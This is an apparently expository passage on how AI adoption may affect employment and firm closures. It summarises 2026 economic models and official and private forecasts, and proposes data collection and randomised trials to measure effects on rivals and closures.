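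A company that supplies AI can also compete with the firms that buy it. Robot makers rarely start selling their customers' products, but a company whose AI translates documents for an agency can offer the same service directly to the agency's clients. The agency could lose those clients to its supplier, and might have lost them even if it had never used AI.

AI has been improving fast enough to make forecasts out of date. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and others to consider three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI could do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. By December 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so AI may already have reached the slow scenario's level for 2030, at least in software.

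### When every firm automates

Competition can push all firms to automate even when they would all earn more if none did. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this using the fact that workers are also customers. Suppose each of ten firms can replace a worker who earns €100 with AI that costs €30. Each replaced worker finds €10 of other income and so loses €90, all of which they would have spent on the ten firms' products.

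A firm that replaces one worker saves €70, but the ten firms together lose €90 in sales. They share that loss equally, so the firm that cut the job loses only €9 and comes out €61 ahead. If all ten firms do the same, each saves €70 but loses €90, and ends up €20 worse off. A firm that kept its worker while the other nine replaced theirs would do even worse, because it would lose €81 in sales and save nothing.

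In general,

sales lost per job = λ × (1 − η) × w,

where w is the wage, η is the share of lost pay that the worker replaces, and λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products. The example uses a λ of 1, which is extreme for a single industry. With the paper's own illustrative values, a λ of 0.5 and an η of 0.3, the loss is €35 per job and automation still raises the firms' combined profits. But in a market with many firms, they automate about twice as much as would be best for them jointly.

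Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider AI that both raises output and cuts costs. Each firm then expects to win customers by automating more than its rivals. Because they all automate more, the gains cancel, as they do when all ten pump makers have robots.

In the basic model, wages don't change and owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Dropping either assumption reduces the excess automation but usually doesn't eliminate it. In another version, new firms enter until the next one couldn't cover its costs. That determines how many firms the market can support, but not which ones AI would save or close, because the firms are identical.

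The model has no foreign competitors either. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's main policy recommendation is a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales that rivals lose when a firm automates it. Such a tax might protect jobs in scenario B, but in scenario A it could send customers to foreign firms that don't pay it.

### AI as a job applicant

A second model, in *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026), simulates a labour market in which AI competes with 300 people for vacancies at 25 firms. People take time to find openings, while each AI applicant can apply to five firms per period. Firms hire the cheapest applicant who can do the job. They also dismiss a person if an AI replacement would save more within 12 periods than the dismissal costs.

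When AI costs 70 per cent of a human wage, its arrival raises unemployment by 4.1 percentage points, or about 12 fewer people in work. Firms expand from 250 positions to 312, but AI fills about a third of them. If AI costs as much as a person, unemployment rises by 9.2 points, even though firms dismiss nobody. Firms expand less without the cost saving, and AI still fills many vacancies because it applies continually.

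The result depends most on how strongly demand responds to price. Unemployment rises by 7.2 points with an elasticity of 1.5 and by only 0.7 points with an elasticity of 4. The lower figure may be too optimistic for a whole economy, because each simulated firm's demand depends only on its own output, so all 25 can expand without taking customers from one another. Real elasticities as high as 4 often reflect customers switching between competing producers, and the producers in a closed market can't all gain from that at once. The lower figure is more plausible for an industry that can take customers from abroad, like the one in scenario A.

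The simulation holds wages fixed and lets firms shrink, but it has no rule for closing them. Fofanah chose simplified values to study how displacement could happen and doesn't offer the results as estimates for any real labour market.

### When adoption outpaces retraining

The same number of job losses can do more damage if they happen quickly. In *Too fast to adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) assumes that AI eventually automates 35 per cent of the work people do, and varies only how long this takes. Displaced workers have to retrain or otherwise adjust before they find new jobs, and at most 2.6 per cent of the workforce can do so each year.

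The largest share of the workforce to lose jobs in a year is

peak job losses = 0.35 × κ / 4,

where κ measures the speed of adoption. In the slower case κ is 0.3, and adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its final level. Job losses then peak at 2.6 per cent of the workforce a year, which is as many people as the system can handle. In the faster case κ is 1, adoption takes 4.4 years, and the peak is 8.75 per cent. Workers wait longer to retrain, and more of them give up.

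In the slower case, 8 per cent of displaced workers leave the labour force permanently, compared with 26 per cent in the faster one. AI has already automated a tenth of the 35 per cent when the model begins, which leaves 31.5 per cent of the workforce to be displaced. Faster adoption therefore raises permanent departures from about 2.5 to 8.2 per cent of the whole workforce.

Levy Yeyati calculates that faster adoption would raise total output only if AI eventually made labour at least 12 per cent more productive. The highest of the three outside estimates he uses for comparison is 9.4 per cent. If people who leave work place some value on their time outside it, a gain of 7.2 per cent would be enough to justify the faster transition.

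The 8 per cent figure comes from a survey of displaced American workers, but the amount of automation and the limit on retraining are assumptions. If the amount of automation were 25 per cent instead of 35, the gain needed to justify faster adoption would fall from 7.2 to 3.8 per cent.

The model also has no firms, so every automated job displaces a worker, even if cheaper services would have let the employer expand and keep everyone, and AI can't save jobs by keeping a firm from closing. This makes the model more useful for studying how the speed of automation affects displaced workers than for predicting how many there will be.

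### Published forecasts and what they leave out

Official American forecasts show little effect of AI on total employment, partly because of the assumptions behind them. BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) show employment growing from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035. BLS assumes full employment in 2035, so its method couldn't produce a forecast of mass unemployment. It also assumes that productivity will grow much as it has in the past. If AI raised productivity equally in every industry, projected output would be higher but projected employment would stay the same.

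BLS adjusts its projections for AI in particular occupations. It expects office and administrative jobs to fall by 752,100, partly because of automation, and computer and mathematical jobs to grow by 7.3 per cent. According to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, staff make such adjustments conservatively, when there is convincing evidence of a change. They adjust totals for occupations and industries rather than for firms, so closures affect the projections only through those totals. BLS warns that its methods would probably not give reasonable results if technology advanced much faster than in the past.

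The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) expects generative AI to raise productivity. In February it projected that labour force participation, the share of adults who work or are looking for work, would fall from 62.5 per cent in 2025 to 61.9 per cent in 2036. It attributes the decline to changes in the make-up of the population, so its explanation does not separately account for firms that AI saves or closes.

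Academic economists expect a larger fall. Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 of them between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast for participation in 2050 was 58.3 per cent, or 55.0 per cent if AI progress was rapid and 59.2 per cent if it was slow. The difference of 4.2 percentage points between the rapid and slow forecasts amounts to about 10 million jobs. Karger and colleagues caution that a world with rapid AI progress might also differ in other ways from one with slow progress.

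The economists were also very unsure. Their combined forecasts for rapid progress give a one-in-five chance that participation falls outside a range of about 45 to 65 per cent. They disagreed about the long run mostly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not of how soon it would arrive. Participation includes the effect of any closures, but a forecast of the total doesn't show how many jobs the economists expected AI to save or eliminate by preventing or causing closures. Participation also counts unemployed people who are still looking for work, so it would miss many of the losses in a sudden wave of layoffs.

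Goldman Sachs expects more disruption within a shorter period. In *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes a forecast by the bank's economist Joseph Briggs that AI could displace up to 9 per cent of workers, while slower hiring reduces employment by another 3 per cent. Briggs assumes that AI eventually raises productivity by 15 per cent. Displaced workers can find other jobs, so the 9 per cent isn't a forecast of net job losses.

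Briggs also found that past automation eliminated jobs mainly during recessions. Across 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4 per cent over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. If AI follows this pattern, a low number of layoffs during an expansion would be weak evidence that few will come later. The forecast counts displaced workers, not closed firms. Weak firms also tend to close during recessions, so economists would struggle to tell which firms AI had pushed out of business and which would have failed anyway.

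Large employers are more optimistic. They expect the world to gain 89 million more jobs than it loses by 2032, according to a World Economic Forum report covered in Euronews' *WEF projects 89 million more jobs by 2032 despite AI disruption* (2026). They expect AI to create and displace more jobs than any other trend, but its net effect to be close to zero. A survey of existing employers leaves out future start-ups, and few managers are likely to predict that their own company will close. Employers may also expect to win the same customers. If ten firms each plan to hire because they expect to take business from the other nine, their combined hiring plans will be too high.

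Because AI's effect on jobs is so uncertain, some economists prefer to publish several scenarios. The Center Square describes a working paper by Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner that examines the US federal budget under four scenarios, from broad productivity gains to major, permanent job displacement. Such scenarios help a government prepare for different outcomes, but they don't show which is most likely.

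### Data that would improve forecasts

The most useful new dataset would link records of AI use to a business register that still lists firms after they close. Because firms rent AI, suppliers' bills could show when each customer started, how much it used and when it stopped. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that a tax authority could require firms to disclose such purchases. The register would add each firm's employment, debts and profits from before it adopted AI, and would have to distinguish a closure from a takeover. Bills would not cover employees' use of AI through personal accounts, so a survey of workers would have to measure that.

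These records would show whether adopters close less often than other firms, but not whether AI is the reason. Giving some firms access earlier than others would help establish that, as the contract reviews did in the Copilot study. A government could offer small firms help with adopting AI and use a lottery to decide which firms get it first.

The lottery should choose towns as well as firms, so that it also measures the effect on rivals. For example, a government could offer a free AI system and training to every letting agency in a third of towns, to half the agencies in another third, and to none in the rest.

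| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Agencies without the offer in half-offer towns, against agencies in no-offer towns | Jobs that adopters take from local rivals |
| All agencies in full-offer towns, against all agencies in no-offer towns | Effect on total jobs when most firms adopt |

The second comparison would give forecasters the figure they can't get by scaling up results from early adopters. It would have to include agencies that opened or closed during the trial. It would measure only the effect of additional AI use, because agencies in the other towns could still rent AI themselves.

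Detecting an effect on closures would take a large trial. If 10 per cent of agencies normally close within three years and AI reduces that to 8 per cent, economists would need about 3,200 agencies in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if they chose whole towns by lottery, because agencies in the same town share a local economy.

This design wouldn't work for online customer support, where the rivals may be in another country. If an AI supplier launched a product in one country a year earlier than in another, economists could compare exports and employment in the two countries. Some tax authorities collect records of sales between businesses, which could show whether a translation agency's former clients had moved to a domestic rival, a foreign one or the company that supplied the agency's AI.

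Better records could also improve the official projections. BLS says that its methods could allow AI to raise productivity more in some industries than in others, but that it has no data for estimating the differences. Records linking AI use to output and employment in each industry would begin to supply that data. Surveys could also ask economists what share of adopters and what share of non-adopters will close within three years. Statistical offices could then check the answers against the register, long before they could check a forecast of the participation rate in 2050.
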